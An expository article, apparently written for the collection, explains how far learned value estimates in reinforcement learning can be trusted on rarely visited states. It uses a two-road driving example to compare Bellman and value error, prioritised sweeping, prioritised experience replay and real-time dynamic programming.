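# How reliable learned value estimates are on states that reinforcement learning rarely visits

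## Values, updates and rarely visited states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training aims to maximize the total reward over time. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from each situation they might be in. These estimates save a lot of computation. For example, a game-playing program with accurate value estimates can look a few moves ahead and score the positions it finds, instead of searching to the end of the game.

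The estimates come from experience, though, and an agent visits some states far more often than others. An agent that practises driving a million times will have very accurate estimates for ordinary traffic but may have almost no data on a blocked tunnel. If its estimate for the blocked tunnel is badly wrong, the error will barely affect its average score, because the tunnel is rarely blocked.

### States, policies and values

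Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to next state $s'$ with reward $r$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

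Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, define the return from time $t$ as the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^{k-1}$. If $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes discounting, which works as long as every run ends.

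The value of a state under a policy is the expected return if the agent starts in that state and follows the policy: $v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$. The value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and then follows the policy. When people mention a state's value without naming a policy, they usually mean its value under the best one.

The most direct way to estimate a state's value is to average the returns the agent has seen after visiting it. This average converges to the true value as the number of visits goes to infinity, but after only two visits it can still be far from it.

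### The two-road example

Suppose a driver makes the same trip every day and can take either of two roads. The long road always gives a reward of 8. The short road gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.999 and leads into a jam with probability 0.001. In the jam, the driver can either wait or push on, perhaps by driving along the hard shoulder and having an accident. Waiting gives a reward of −10, and pushing on gives −5,000. Rewards are not discounted.

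The true values take one line each. Short road, then waiting in any jam:

$$0.999 \times 10 + 0.001 \times (-10) = 9.98$$

Short road, then pushing on in any jam:

$$0.999 \times 10 + 0.001 \times (-5{,}000) = 4.99$$

So the best plan is to take the short road and wait if there is a jam. Taking the short road and pushing on through a jam is worse than never taking the short road.

Suppose a learner has everything right except the value of pushing on in the jam, which it estimates at +5 instead of −5,000. It then calculates that taking the short road and pushing on is worth $9.99 + 0.001 \times 5 = 9.995$.

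| Plan | True value | Learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Long road | 8 | 8 |
| Short road, wait in a jam | 9.98 | 9.98 |
| Short road, push on in a jam | 4.99 | 9.995 |

The learner picks the last row, the worst of the three, because it wrongly estimates that row to be worth 0.015 more than the best one. It gives up a certain 8 for a plan worth 4.99 because of one wrong value, in a state it meets once in 1,000 trips. The other 999 trips give a reward of 10, exactly as predicted, and a tester would have to watch thousands of trips to be fairly sure of seeing one jam.

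A wrong value does this kind of damage only if it changes which action looks best. If the learner had valued pushing on at −2,000, the error of 3,000 would be harmless, because waiting, at −10, would still look better. The plan goes wrong once the estimate for pushing on rises above −10, and a further error of a few units then makes no difference to what the driver does. In choosing a measure of accuracy, Sutton and Barto note that the purpose of learning values is to find a better policy, and that the best values for that purpose need not have the smallest average error.

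### Backups and bootstrapping

Averaging whole returns is slow, and most methods use a shortcut. The value of a state must equal the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. This is the Bellman equation, and turning it into an instruction gives the Bellman backup:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\bigr]$$

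A backup replaces the old value of $s$ with a probability-weighted result computed from the current estimates for the possible next states. To learn the values of the best policy, the backup takes the maximum over actions instead of the average over the policy's choices.

The estimates on the right-hand side may themselves be wrong. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping, and *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) treats it as one of the central ideas of the field. Bootstrapping lets information spread between states. If the learner discovers that some state is terrible, one backup passes that information to the states just before it, another passes it to the states before those, and so on back to the start.

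Errors in value estimates spread in the same way. The learner's 9.995 for the short road comes from a correct backup, $0.999 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 5$, and the only mistake is the 5, its estimate for the jam, which is off by 5,005. The backup multiplies that error by the probability of a jam, so the estimate at the start is off by 5.005. This is small enough to look like noise compared with the original error, but it still reverses the choice of road.

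Repeated backups correct such errors if they reach every state. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, restate the standard guarantee that, for the values of a fixed policy, one round of backups over all states and actions shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Sutton and Barto explain that the agent can back up states in any order, some of them many times before others are backed up once, and still converge to the right values as long as it never permanently stops backing up any state. In the two-road example, two backups would be enough, first one in the jam, which replaces +5 with −5,000, and then one at the start.

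The condition cannot be met in practice in a large problem. Backgammon has more than $10^{20}$ states. Sutton and Barto say that a single pass over them, at a million updates per second, would take more than a thousand years, but the calculation gives about three million years. Any practical method therefore has to choose which states to update.

In large problems, the learner cannot store a separate value for each state, so it uses a function, typically a neural network, with far fewer adjustable weights than there are states. Changing a weight to correct the value of one state then shifts the values of many others. A state that has never been visited still gets a value, generalised from states that the network represents similarly. Because the weights cannot fit every state exactly, improving accuracy on some states usually reduces it on others.

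Rarity alone does not necessarily make value estimates unreliable. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) reports that a rare event can be predicted accurately from data much shorter than the typical wait for it. Bootstrapping may explain this. If a disaster lies at the end of a chain of steps, a learner that has seen each step several times can work out the value of the whole chain without ever having seen it run from start to finish. This does not help with the jam, because a single step leads into it, and a learner that has never tried pushing on there can only guess the value of doing so.

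### Bellman error and value error

There are two ways to say how wrong an estimate is, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating one as a stand-in for the other. The value error is the gap between the estimate and the true value. The Bellman error is the gap between the estimate and what a backup would make it. Fujimoto and colleagues write them, for a state and action, as

$$\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$$

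$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r + \gamma Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

where $Q$ is the estimate and $Q^\pi$ the truth. The value error is the one that matters, and usually nobody can compute it, because that would take the true values. The Bellman error needs only the learner's own numbers and a model of what happens next.

The Bellman error is the value error at a state-action pair minus the discounted expected value error one step later, $\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')]$. If the two value errors are in the same direction, they cancel. At the start of the short road, the value error is 5.005 and the expected value error one step later is $0.001 \times 5{,}005 = 5.005$, so the Bellman error is zero.

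The cancellation can be large even without rarely visited states. Fujimoto and colleagues show that with $\gamma = 0.99$, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error from about 0.5 to 100.

Their argument about missing data bears most directly on rare states. If the Bellman error is zero at every state and action that the policy can reach, the value error must be zero too. If the data lack even one reachable transition, this guarantee no longer holds. Their example has two states and no rewards, so every true value is 0. The data contain only the step from the first state to the second. If the first value is any number $C$ and the second is $C/\gamma$, the Bellman error on the data is zero, but the value error can be arbitrarily large. The jam corresponds to the second state. A backup there would immediately expose an error of 5,005, but only if training performs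 one.

This also happens outside toy problems. On standard benchmark tasks, Fujimoto and colleagues trained value functions on a million transitions from the policy being evaluated. Of the three methods they compared, the one that minimised Bellman error directly achieved the lowest Bellman error, but the methods ranked differently by value error. When the data came from a different policy, methods that minimise Bellman error directly found value functions with almost no Bellman error but large value error.

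An agent without a model cannot compute the Bellman error directly, because it sees only one outcome per visit. It instead computes a gap, the temporal-difference error, from that single outcome. The average of this error over many visits equals the Bellman error, but the average of its square does not equal the square of the Bellman error, and the difference can favour wrong values. At the start of the short road, for example, the correct values for the best plan (9.98 at the start, −10 in the jam) give a gap of 0.02 on an ordinary trip and −19.98 on a trip into the jam, for a mean square of about 0.4. The learner's wrong values give gaps of 0.005 and −4.995 and a mean square of about 0.025, so they look sixteen times better when judged at the start alone. Sutton and Barto give a three-state example in which the true values also do not have the smallest squared error.

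The alternative is to estimate the value error directly. Experimenters usually pick a number of states, simulate many runs from each, and treat the average return as the true value, as Sajed, Chung and White (2018) describe in *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions*. They found that published studies had chosen the numbers of states and runs by intuition, from as few as 10 runs per state to 5,000 runs from each of 5,000 states. Their own measure is a percentage error with a cap, so even a very bad estimate counts as, say, 200% wrong at most. This is sensible for comparing learning algorithms, but the measure would barely register an error in the jam, which accounts for about 0.001 of the visits and so can add at most about 0.002 to the average.

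### Rare in training, rare in use, and important

An average over states needs weights, and the common choice is the visitation distribution, the share of time that a policy or training process spends in each state. For tasks made of separate runs, Sutton and Barto compute it from the expected number of visits per run, $\eta(s)$:

$$\mu(s) = \frac{\eta(s)}{\sum_{s'} \eta(s')}$$

A driver who always takes the short road makes one decision at the start of each trip and an average of 0.001 decisions in the jam, so the jam accounts for just under one in a thousand decisions. It accounts for none if the driver always takes the long road. The distribution of visited states depends on the policy, so changing the policy can add states to the distribution or remove them.

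This is why "rare" needs a qualifier. A state is rare in training if it receives few updates, and rare in use if the finished system seldom reaches it. Many states are rare in both senses, but a state can be rare in only one. Suppose the learner trained when jams were one in a thousand, and roadworks then make them one in twenty. Waiting in the jam still gives the short road a value of 9, well above the long road, but pushing on gives it −240.5.

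An event's importance is separate from its probability. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) defines a rare event as one that has a low probability and a large effect on the value function, meaning that removing it from the model would substantially change the value of at least one state. The paper studies cases such as a failed link in a computer network or a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. Rain that falls on one trip in a thousand would not count if it caused no delays, because removing it would not substantially change any state's value.

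Their test measures a state's importance for a given policy, so the jam's importance depends on how the driver responds to it. Without jams the short road is worth 10. Jams lower that to 9.98 for a driver who waits and to 4.99 for a driver who pushes on, so by this standard the jam is important only for the driver who handles it badly. That is reasonable for estimating the value of a fixed policy accurately, which was the aim of Frank and colleagues. A tester needs a broader standard because the policy itself is in doubt. For a tester, a state is important if a wrong value there would lead to a harmful action, or if something could make the state common: a change in the environment, an opponent who steers towards it, or the planner itself. A planner steers towards states with high estimated values, so it would have steered towards jams if the learner had valued them at +50.

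The example leaves three questions. Which states does a learner update, given that it cannot update them all? What happens to the values of the states it does not update? And how would a tester, who does not know the true values either, find out that a plan depends on a wrong one? On the first question, *Prioritized Sweeping / Queue-Dyna* (Kaelbling, 1996) describes a well-known rule, prioritised sweeping, which directs updates to the states that lead into a state whose value has just changed. This rule cannot help with the jam until something first changes the jam's value.

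## Prioritised sweeping and prioritised replay: updating where values are changing

Given a model, the simplest way to compute the best values is value iteration, which backs up every state in turn and repeats the sweep until the values stop changing. Most of these backups don't change any values. Wingate and Seppi (2005), in *Prioritization Methods for Accelerating MDP Solvers*, point out that if only a few states changed value during the last sweep, the only useful backups in the next one are for states that can lead to those few, because any other backup recomputes the existing value.

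The order of the backups also affects how many are needed. In a corridor of 1,000 states with a reward at the far end, a sweep that starts at the near end carries the reward back by only one state, because almost every backup uses a neighbour's value before that value has changed. Filling in the corridor this way takes 1,000 sweeps, or a million backups. If the sweep starts at the reward end, 1,000 backups are enough. Wingate and Seppi note that, for problems without loops, the work grows in proportion to the number of states if the order is right, and on average with the square of that number if the order is arbitrary.

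*Prioritized Sweeping* (Moore and Atkeson, 1993) presented an algorithm that finds something close to the backward order by itself while the agent is still exploring.

### How prioritised sweeping works

The algorithm builds its model by counting. If the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $N(s,a)$ times, and has landed in $s'$ on $N(s,a,s')$ of them, the usual estimate of the transition probability is

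$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

and the estimated reward is the average reward so far. For each state the algorithm also keeps a list of predecessors, meaning the states that have led directly to it in the agent's experience. Finally, it keeps a priority queue, which holds the states awaiting a backup, with the most urgent at the top.

After every real step the algorithm runs a short loop, which Moore and Atkeson, in *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, their shorter conference paper, set out roughly as follows:

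1. Update the counts for the state that the agent has just left, and put that state at the top of the queue.
2. Take the top state $s$ off the queue, back it up, and record the size of the change in its value, $|\Delta V(s)|$.
3. For each predecessor $\bar{s}$, and each action $\bar{a}$ that can lead from it to $s$, compute the priority $p = \hat{P}(s \mid \bar{s},\bar{a}) \times |\Delta V(s)|$.
4. If the predecessor is not on the queue, add it with priority $p$. If it is there with a lower priority, raise it to $p$.
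5. Go back to step 2, until the queue is empty or the allowance of backups for this step runs out.

The priority is an upper limit on how far the change in the value of $s$ could move a predecessor's value. The value of a state that leads to $s$ half the time could change by up to half as much as the value of $s$ did, and the value of a state that leads there once in a thousand tries could change by up to a thousandth as much. Moore and Atkeson's listing queues every predecessor, however small its priority. Common implementations keep the queue short by leaving out predecessors whose priority falls below a threshold.

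Kaelbling describes the algorithm's behaviour in terms of surprise. When the agent stumbles on a goal, the values near it change a lot, and the algorithm updates states backwards along the paths that lead there. When a real step turns out as predicted, its backup changes nothing, and the algorithm uses the spare computation for the next item in the queue.

Peng and Williams independently developed a very similar method called Queue-Dyna, named after Dyna, an earlier method that mixes real steps with backups at randomly chosen points of a learned model. As van Seijen and Sutton explain in *Planning by Prioritized Sweeping with Small Backups* (2013), the two versions differ in what the queue holds. Moore and Atkeson queue whole states, and each backup recomputes a state's value from all its actions and all their possible successors. Peng and Williams queue combinations of a state, an action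 and one successor, so each backup takes less computation but changes the value less. Van Seijen and Sutton's method subtracts a successor's old contribution and adds its new one, so the computation per backup doesn't depend on the number of successors.

### How much time it saves

Moore and Atkeson's first test was a pure prediction problem. A random system had 500 states, sixteen of them end points coloured black or white, and the learner had to estimate the probability of ending in white from every state. Averaged over ten systems, prioritised sweeping had an error of 0.024 after 100,000 observations, the same as a method that re-solved the whole model after each observation. When each method instead had 300 seconds of computing time, prioritised sweeping's error was 0.021, compared with 0.23 for the re-solving method and 0.079 for temporal-difference learning, which updates from each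 step once and keeps no model.

They then ran experiments on mazes with a reward at one goal state and a discount factor of 0.99. The fairest comparison is with a version of Dyna that used the same optimistic exploration rule, because the two methods then differ mainly in which backups they perform. Both could process up to ten states per real step. The numbers are the steps of experience each method needed before 98% of its later decisions were optimal.

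| States in the maze | Optimistic Dyna | Prioritised sweeping |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 300 | 150 |
| 117 | 900 | 1,200 |
| 605 | 21,000 | 6,000 |
| 4,528 | 245,000 | 59,000 |

Prioritised sweeping's advantage over optimistic Dyna grows with the size of the maze, though prioritised sweeping did worse on the 117-state maze. The advantage shrinks as moves become more random. When Moore and Atkeson randomly corrupted half the requested moves, the largest maze took 200,000 steps with prioritised sweeping and 310,000 with optimistic Dyna.

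Moore and Atkeson's hardest task was to move and rotate a rod through a maze with up to 15,000 states. Prioritised sweeping converged in 14,000 steps and 330 seconds, compared with 55,000 steps and 1,500 seconds for optimistic Dyna. Raising the limit on backups per step from 100 to 2,000 only reduced prioritised sweeping's total to 13,500 steps. Moore and Atkeson concluded that 100 well-chosen backups per step were enough to make almost full use of the observations.

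All of this evidence is about speed. The maze test counts only the decisions the agent makes, so a wrong choice in a state it almost never enters can fall within the remaining 2%.

Wingate and Seppi later compared three ways of ordering updates. The first picks the state with the largest Bellman error, which is close to what prioritised sweeping does. The second adds the state's current value to its Bellman error, so that values in high-valued regions settle before they spread to other states. The third is plain value iteration. None was best on every problem. The Bellman-error rule did best on problems with long one-way chains of dependence, but it spread values quickly whether or not they were final, so it had to correct large regions later. Plain value iteration did well when nearly every state depended on nearly every other.

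They also found that maintaining the queue can take more time than it saves. On a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, one prioritised method made half as many backups as value iteration but took far longer, because each backup required several queue operations. Prioritising blocks of about 200 states instead of single states cut the time by about a factor of 100, to 1.2 seconds on the largest version of the task.

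### The two-road example under priorities

The driver's problem shows how the priority formula works for a rare state. Suppose the model has the right probability of a jam, 0.001, the jam's value starts at 0, and the threshold is 0.05. The short road is then worth $0.999 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 0 = 9.99$.

Take first a driver whose policy is to wait. A backup lowers the jam's value from 0 to −10, and the start of the trip gets priority

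$$0.001 \times |{-10} - 0| = 0.01$$

This is below the threshold, so the algorithm skips the start and leaves the short road's value at 9.99 instead of 9.98. The skip is harmless because the long road is worth only 8.

If a driver's policy is to push on and the reward of −5,000 is already in the model, the jam's value falls from 0 to −5,000. The start then gets priority $0.001 \times 5{,}000 = 5$, a hundred times the threshold. The next backup lowers the short road's value to 4.99, and the long road becomes the better choice. The rule works very well here because a state that accounts for one decision in a thousand goes to the top of the queue when the change there is large enough to matter.

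If no driver has ever pushed on, the model contains no outcome for that action, so the learner's guess stays at +5. Backing up the jam changes nothing, so the start's priority is zero. The start's estimate of 9.995 is already consistent with the +5. Once the other values have settled, the queue is empty, which normally means that planning has finished, but the learner is left with the worst of the three plans.

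A learner that acts on its own estimates will push on in its first jam and have an accident. Once the −5,000 is in the model, a single backup of the jam changes the plan from pushing on to waiting. Prioritised sweeping therefore needs one accident, and only one, to correct the plan. Its priorities measure how much a known change could affect values elsewhere, not how wrong a value is when no experience has yet contradicted it.

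The threshold has a smaller weakness, because the algorithm computes a priority for each change separately and keeps the highest instead of adding them up. If the short road has sixty hazards, each with probability 0.001, and the value of each has just fallen by 40, then each gives the start a priority of 0.04. That is below the threshold, although together the hazards lower the value of the short road by 2.4 and make the long road better. An agent that is still driving corrects this on its next trip, when the start goes to the top of the queue as the latest state. A planner that only works through a stored model makes no further trips, so it needs a lower threshold.

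### What the convergence proof guarantees

A priority queue can leave a state unselected forever, so prioritised sweeping does not obviously meet the condition that every state keeps receiving backups. In *Prioritized Sweeping Converges to the Optimal Value Function*, Li and Littman (2008) gave what they believed to be the first formal proof that prioritised sweeping and its variants, used as planning algorithms, still converge to the optimal values.

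Wingate and Seppi explain why ignoring some states can be safe. Their algorithm eventually backs up any state whose Bellman error exceeds a small tolerance, and a state whose error never exceeds it never needs a backup. They also give a bound for deciding when to stop. If $M$ is the largest Bellman error in any state, every value is within about $M/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest error of 0.05, every value is within about 5 of optimal.

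A planning algorithm takes its model as given, though, so "optimal" here means optimal for that model. If the model lacks the accident, the estimates provably converge to the values for a world without the accident, and the bound shows how close they are to those values. Li and Littman also leave the rate of convergence open, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the values after any particular number of backups.

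The conditions for convergence are much stronger when the agent learns its model as it goes. *Convergence of Indirect Adaptive Asynchronous Value Iteration Algorithms* covers this case and infers from its result that prioritised sweeping converges. Its conditions include that the estimated probabilities and rewards approach the true ones, and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which rarely visited states do not satisfy.

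Prioritised sweeping accurately works out the consequences of its model, but with few samples the model can be wrong in either direction. After 1,000 trips on the short road, there is still a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) that the driver has met no jam. The estimated probability of a jam is then zero, and the model records no predecessors of the jam, so a change in the jam's value cannot reach other states. The model can also overestimate the probability. If the driver waits in jams and meets one on the fifth trip, the estimated probability is one in five and the short road's estimated value is $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$. A driver who always takes the road with the higher estimate then switches to the long road and never collects the trips that would correct the mistake. This happens whenever the first jam comes within the first nine trips, as it does for just under 1% of drivers.

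### Optimism about actions with little data

Moore and Atkeson dealt with missing data by steering exploration towards the parts of the problem where the agent had little of it, which the algorithm can identify because it stores every transition. They did this with "optimism in the face of uncertainty". In a common form of this rule, planning treats any action that the agent has tried fewer than $m$ times as if it had the highest possible value. The agent then either finds that the action is good or collects enough data to replace the optimistic value with a lower one.

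In the rod task, neither a highly tuned Dyna without the optimistic rule nor Q-learning, which learns action values without a model, got even a quarter of the way to the goal in 200,000 steps. Both methods that used the optimistic rule solved the task. Much of the apparent benefit of choosing backups well therefore came from collecting better data.

Optimism would also fill the gap in the driver's model. Pushing on would start with an attractive value, and the driver would try it $m$ times before giving it up. With $m = 5$, the driver would have five accidents, at 5,000 each, and would need about 5,000 trips on the short road to meet enough jams. In a simulator, the accidents do no harm and a designer can start the car in the jam. On a real road, the rule is unacceptable for the actions whose values most need checking. Pessimism about untried actions would avoid the accidents here, but the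 driver would never discover that some untried action is good.

### From tables to shared weights

Everything so far assumes a separate stored value for each state. *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping* (Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2008) extends the method to linear function approximation, in which a state's value is a weighted sum of numerical features. This version works backwards from features to the features that precede them, instead of from state to state.

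Their main theorem shows that, for a fixed policy and a linear model that meets certain stability conditions, the planning updates converge to the same weights whatever distribution of states they start from, provided that the distribution covers every direction of the feature space. If the model is the best linear fit to a set of observed transitions, these are the weights that least-squares temporal-difference learning, a standard method, would compute directly from the same transitions. The data alone therefore determine the final weights, and a well-chosen order of updates only reaches them sooner. No such theorem holds for neural networks, where the order and frequency of updates can change the result.

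### Prioritised experience replay

A neural network that works from screen images has no table of states or list of their predecessors. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) adapted the idea by ranking remembered experience instead of states. It built on the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which had learned to play many Atari video games at a human level. DQN uses experience replay, which means it stores its latest million transitions (each a state, the action, the reward and the next state) and trains on random samples of them. Ordinarily, every stored transition is equally likely to be chosen.

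Schaul and colleagues sample transition $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

where $\delta_i$ is the temporal-difference error from the last time the network trained on that transition. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every probability above zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect: at 0 all transitions are equally likely, and the Atari experiments used 0.6 for this version. New transitions enter with the highest priority in the memory. A second version uses the transition's rank in a sorted list instead of the size of its error, so that one enormous error cannot dominate.

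Sampling some transitions more often than they occurred distorts the average that the network is trying to learn. To compensate, the method multiplies each update by an importance weight,

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N \cdot P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of stored transitions, and then divides all the weights by the largest one. With $\beta = 1$ the correction is complete. Schaul and colleagues begin with a partial correction and raise $\beta$ to 1 by the end of training.

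The two formulas partly undo each other. Suppose the driver's memory holds 1,000 trips on the short road, one of which ended in a jam and an accident. With the learner's wrong values, 999 transitions have an error of 0.005, the step into the jam has an error of 4.995, and the accident has an error of 5,005. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the accident gets about 79% of all samples, although it is one of 1,001 transitions. But with $\beta = 1$, its weight is about 1/4,000 that of an ordinary trip. Together, the two formulas give the accident 1/1,001 of the total expected weight in the network's updates, the same share as under uniform sampling.

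In a table this makes no difference to the final value, because updates to other states don't change the accident's entry. It does matter in a network, where states share weights. The network learns from the accident sooner, in many small steps instead of a few big ones, but with full correction the final compromise between states still depends on how often each transition occurs in memory. Giving rare states more weight in the final value function requires leaving the correction incomplete and accepting the bias.

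Priorities also become outdated. Recomputing a million errors after every update would take too much computation, so a transition keeps its old priority until the network trains on it again. Schaul and colleagues warn that if the method always picked the largest error, a transition with a small error on first visit might be dropped from the memory before it was replayed. Random sampling reduces this risk but does not remove it, since a value that was right when the transition was stored can become wrong while the transition's priority stays low.

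More basically, replay can only choose among stored transitions, and the method assumes that it doesn't control what is stored. If the memory holds no attempt to push on, no setting of $\alpha$ will produce one. Even a recorded accident is temporary, because once the driver has learned to wait, no new accidents arrive, and the old one disappears after another million transitions. A table would keep the −5,000, but a network might lose it as its weights continue to change.

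Within those limits, prioritised replay performed well in early tests. Schaul and colleagues built a chain of states in which any wrong action ends the run, so that random play reaches the reward with probability $2^{-n}$ for a chain of length $n$. With one successful transition in memory, prioritised replay needed far fewer updates than uniform replay, sometimes by orders of magnitude. On Atari, it raised DQN's score on 41 of 49 games, and the median score rose from 48% to 106% of the gap between random play and a human player. Added to Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, it raised the median over 57 games from 111% to 128%.

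Schaul and colleagues also ran a small test outside reinforcement learning that bears more directly on rare cases. They removed 99% of the training examples of the digits 0 to 4 from a standard set of handwritten digits. A classifier trained on examples sampled by error, without importance weights, did almost as well on a balanced test as one trained with the rare digits weighted 100 times as heavily. Sampling by error can therefore improve performance on rare examples when the data include some and nothing cancels the extra sampling.

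The Atari scores are weaker evidence about rare disasters because the program clipped all rewards and errors to the range −1 to 1 for stability. With the same clipping, waiting in the jam and pushing on would both earn −1, so no replay scheme could teach the driver to prefer waiting.

### Whether it helps neural networks

*Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) tests where prioritised replay helps. It uses a chain of 50 states with a single reward at the far end, where working backwards from the reward should help most. It compares uniform replay with Schaul and colleagues' full method, a simpler version that samples purely by error, and a version that filters out noise using a learned estimate of the average error.

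All three prioritised methods needed less data than uniform replay to learn the values of a fixed random policy when each state had its own table entry. With a small neural network the advantage shrank, and the stripped-down version at first made the values worse. Panahi and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which repeatedly sampling the rewarding final step also raises the network's estimates for nearby states, producing new errors that lead the method to sample those states heavily too. Computing the training targets from an older copy of the network, refreshed only every few hundred updates, reduced the overestimates but also slowed the backward spread of values that prioritisation was supposed to speed up.

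The benefit mostly disappeared when the agent had to choose its own actions. In the table version of the chain, none of the prioritised methods beat uniform replay, and with networks the differences were too small to tell the methods apart over 50 runs. Sampling each batch without repeats helped the table version but had no clear effect with networks. Recomputing every priority as often as every ten steps did not help the networks, so stale priorities are probably not the main problem. On four further control tasks, with 100 runs each, no prioritised method learned faster than uniform replay.

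One of those tasks contained a rare, heavily penalised event, a fall from a cliff. With uniform replay, the average learning curve showed only a small dip, but in individual runs the agent's performance collapsed from time to time, even late in training. Schaul and colleagues' method and the stripped-down version had the same trouble to a lesser degree, and the versions based on average error were noticeably steadier. This is a single small environment, but it is the result closest to the driver's problem.

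Newer work has not overturned this conclusion. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), a small study of balancing a pole on a cart, found that prioritised replay learned in slightly fewer episodes but was no more accurate, and took about two minutes to run instead of 20 seconds. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still presents the method as a way to learn more efficiently, a description that fits the original Atari results better than the later tests. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method to training language and vision-language models.

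Other recent work focuses on noise. A large temporal-difference error may mean that the estimate is wrong, or only that the outcome was unlucky. Even with correct values for the best plan, the driver's errors stay at 0.02 on an ordinary trip and 19.98 on a trip into the jam, however long training continues. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and one jam per 1,000 trips, the step into the jam takes up about 6% of all samples, about sixty times its share of the memory, although the agent has nothing left to learn from it. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims that such sampling leaves the agent unable to solve its task. That is too strong as a general statement, given the Atari scores, but Schaul and colleagues describe their test environments as nearly deterministic, so those scores are weak evidence about noisy ones.

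Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, try to separate the two causes. They train a group of networks and estimate how much of the uncertainty about a value could be removed by more learning and how much comes from chance in the environment. They base each transition's priority on the ratio of the two. They report better scores than several baselines, including ordinary prioritised replay, across 57 Atari games. For the driver, a good estimate would stop the replay of jams that are already valued correctly and leave more training for transitions whose values are still wrong. But it could not prioritise pushing on until the memory contained at least one attempt.

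## Trial-based updates: learning along simulated runs

Prioritised sweeping works backwards from whichever value has just changed, regardless of where the agent will start, so it can perform many backups on states that the agent will never enter. Trial-based methods instead simulate runs, called trials, from the start state and back up the states that each run passes through.

The best-known of these methods is real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), which Barto, Bradtke and Singh introduced in *Learning to act using real-time dynamic-programming* (1995). It is called "real-time" because, in the original setting, an agent improves its value estimates while it acts. Later work mostly runs the trials in a simulator before the agent acts, using a known model of the transitions and rewards.

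### How a trial works

Papers on RTDP usually count costs instead of rewards. The value of a state is then the expected total cost of getting from there to a goal, and lower is better. (In the two-road example, which uses rewards, higher is still better.) Bonet and Geffner, in *Solving Stochastic Shortest-Path Problems with RTDP*, set out a trial in these steps:

1. Begin in the start state.
2. For each action, add its cost to the probability-weighted average of the current values of the states it can lead to.
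3. Choose the action with the lowest total, which is called the greedy action.
4. Replace the state's value with that total. This is the Bellman backup.
5. Draw the next state at random, using the model's probabilities for the chosen action.
6. End the trial if the new state is a goal. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The next trial begins at the start state with the improved values. The program stores values only for the states it has visited and computes an initial value for any other state when a backup needs one. Memory use therefore depends on how many states the trials visit, not on the total number of states in the problem.

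Helmert and Röger's lecture slides, *Planning and Optimization*, trace RTDP on a 20-cell grid where the agent can get stuck in some cells. The first trial runs along the left-hand edge. By the end of the sixteenth, the estimated cost from the start has risen from 7.00 to 8.50, and the route has moved over by one column. Two cells on the old route still have their values from the first trial, 5.31 and 4.31, because later trials followed a better route that bypassed them.

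### Why the starting values must be optimistic

RTDP always takes the action that currently looks best, with no random exploration. It finds the best policy only if the starting values are optimistic, meaning at least as good as the optimal values in every state.

In the two-road example, suppose the jam starts with a value of −5,000, although a driver who waits there loses only 10. The short road then looks worth 4.99, so every trial takes the long road, which is worth 8. Because no trial enters the jam, its value never changes. If the jam starts at 0 instead, the short road looks worth 9.99, so the trials take it, and eventually one enters the jam and lowers its value to −10. Trials therefore correct optimistic errors by visiting the states that look good, but leave pessimistic errors in place because they avoid the states that look bad.

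Bonet and Geffner compute optimistic values by pretending that the agent can choose each action's outcome as well as the action. For the driver, this means assuming that the road is always clear. The simplified problem involves no chance, so an ordinary shortest-path method can solve it.

Such values can be a very poor guide to action until the trials have corrected them. *Bounded Real-Time Dynamic Programming* (McMahan, Likhachev and Gordon, 2005) gives an example with one state and two actions. The first action costs 1 and leaves the agent where it is. The second costs 10 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1, so the true expected cost of reaching the goal is $10/0.1 = 100$. The optimistic starting value is 10, the cost of reaching the goal on the first attempt. With that value, the estimated cost is $1 + 10 = 11$ for the first action and $10 + 0.9 \times 10 = 19$ for the second, so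 the agent picks the first, which never reaches the goal. Each backup then raises the value by 1, and the second action looks as good as the first only after 80 backups.

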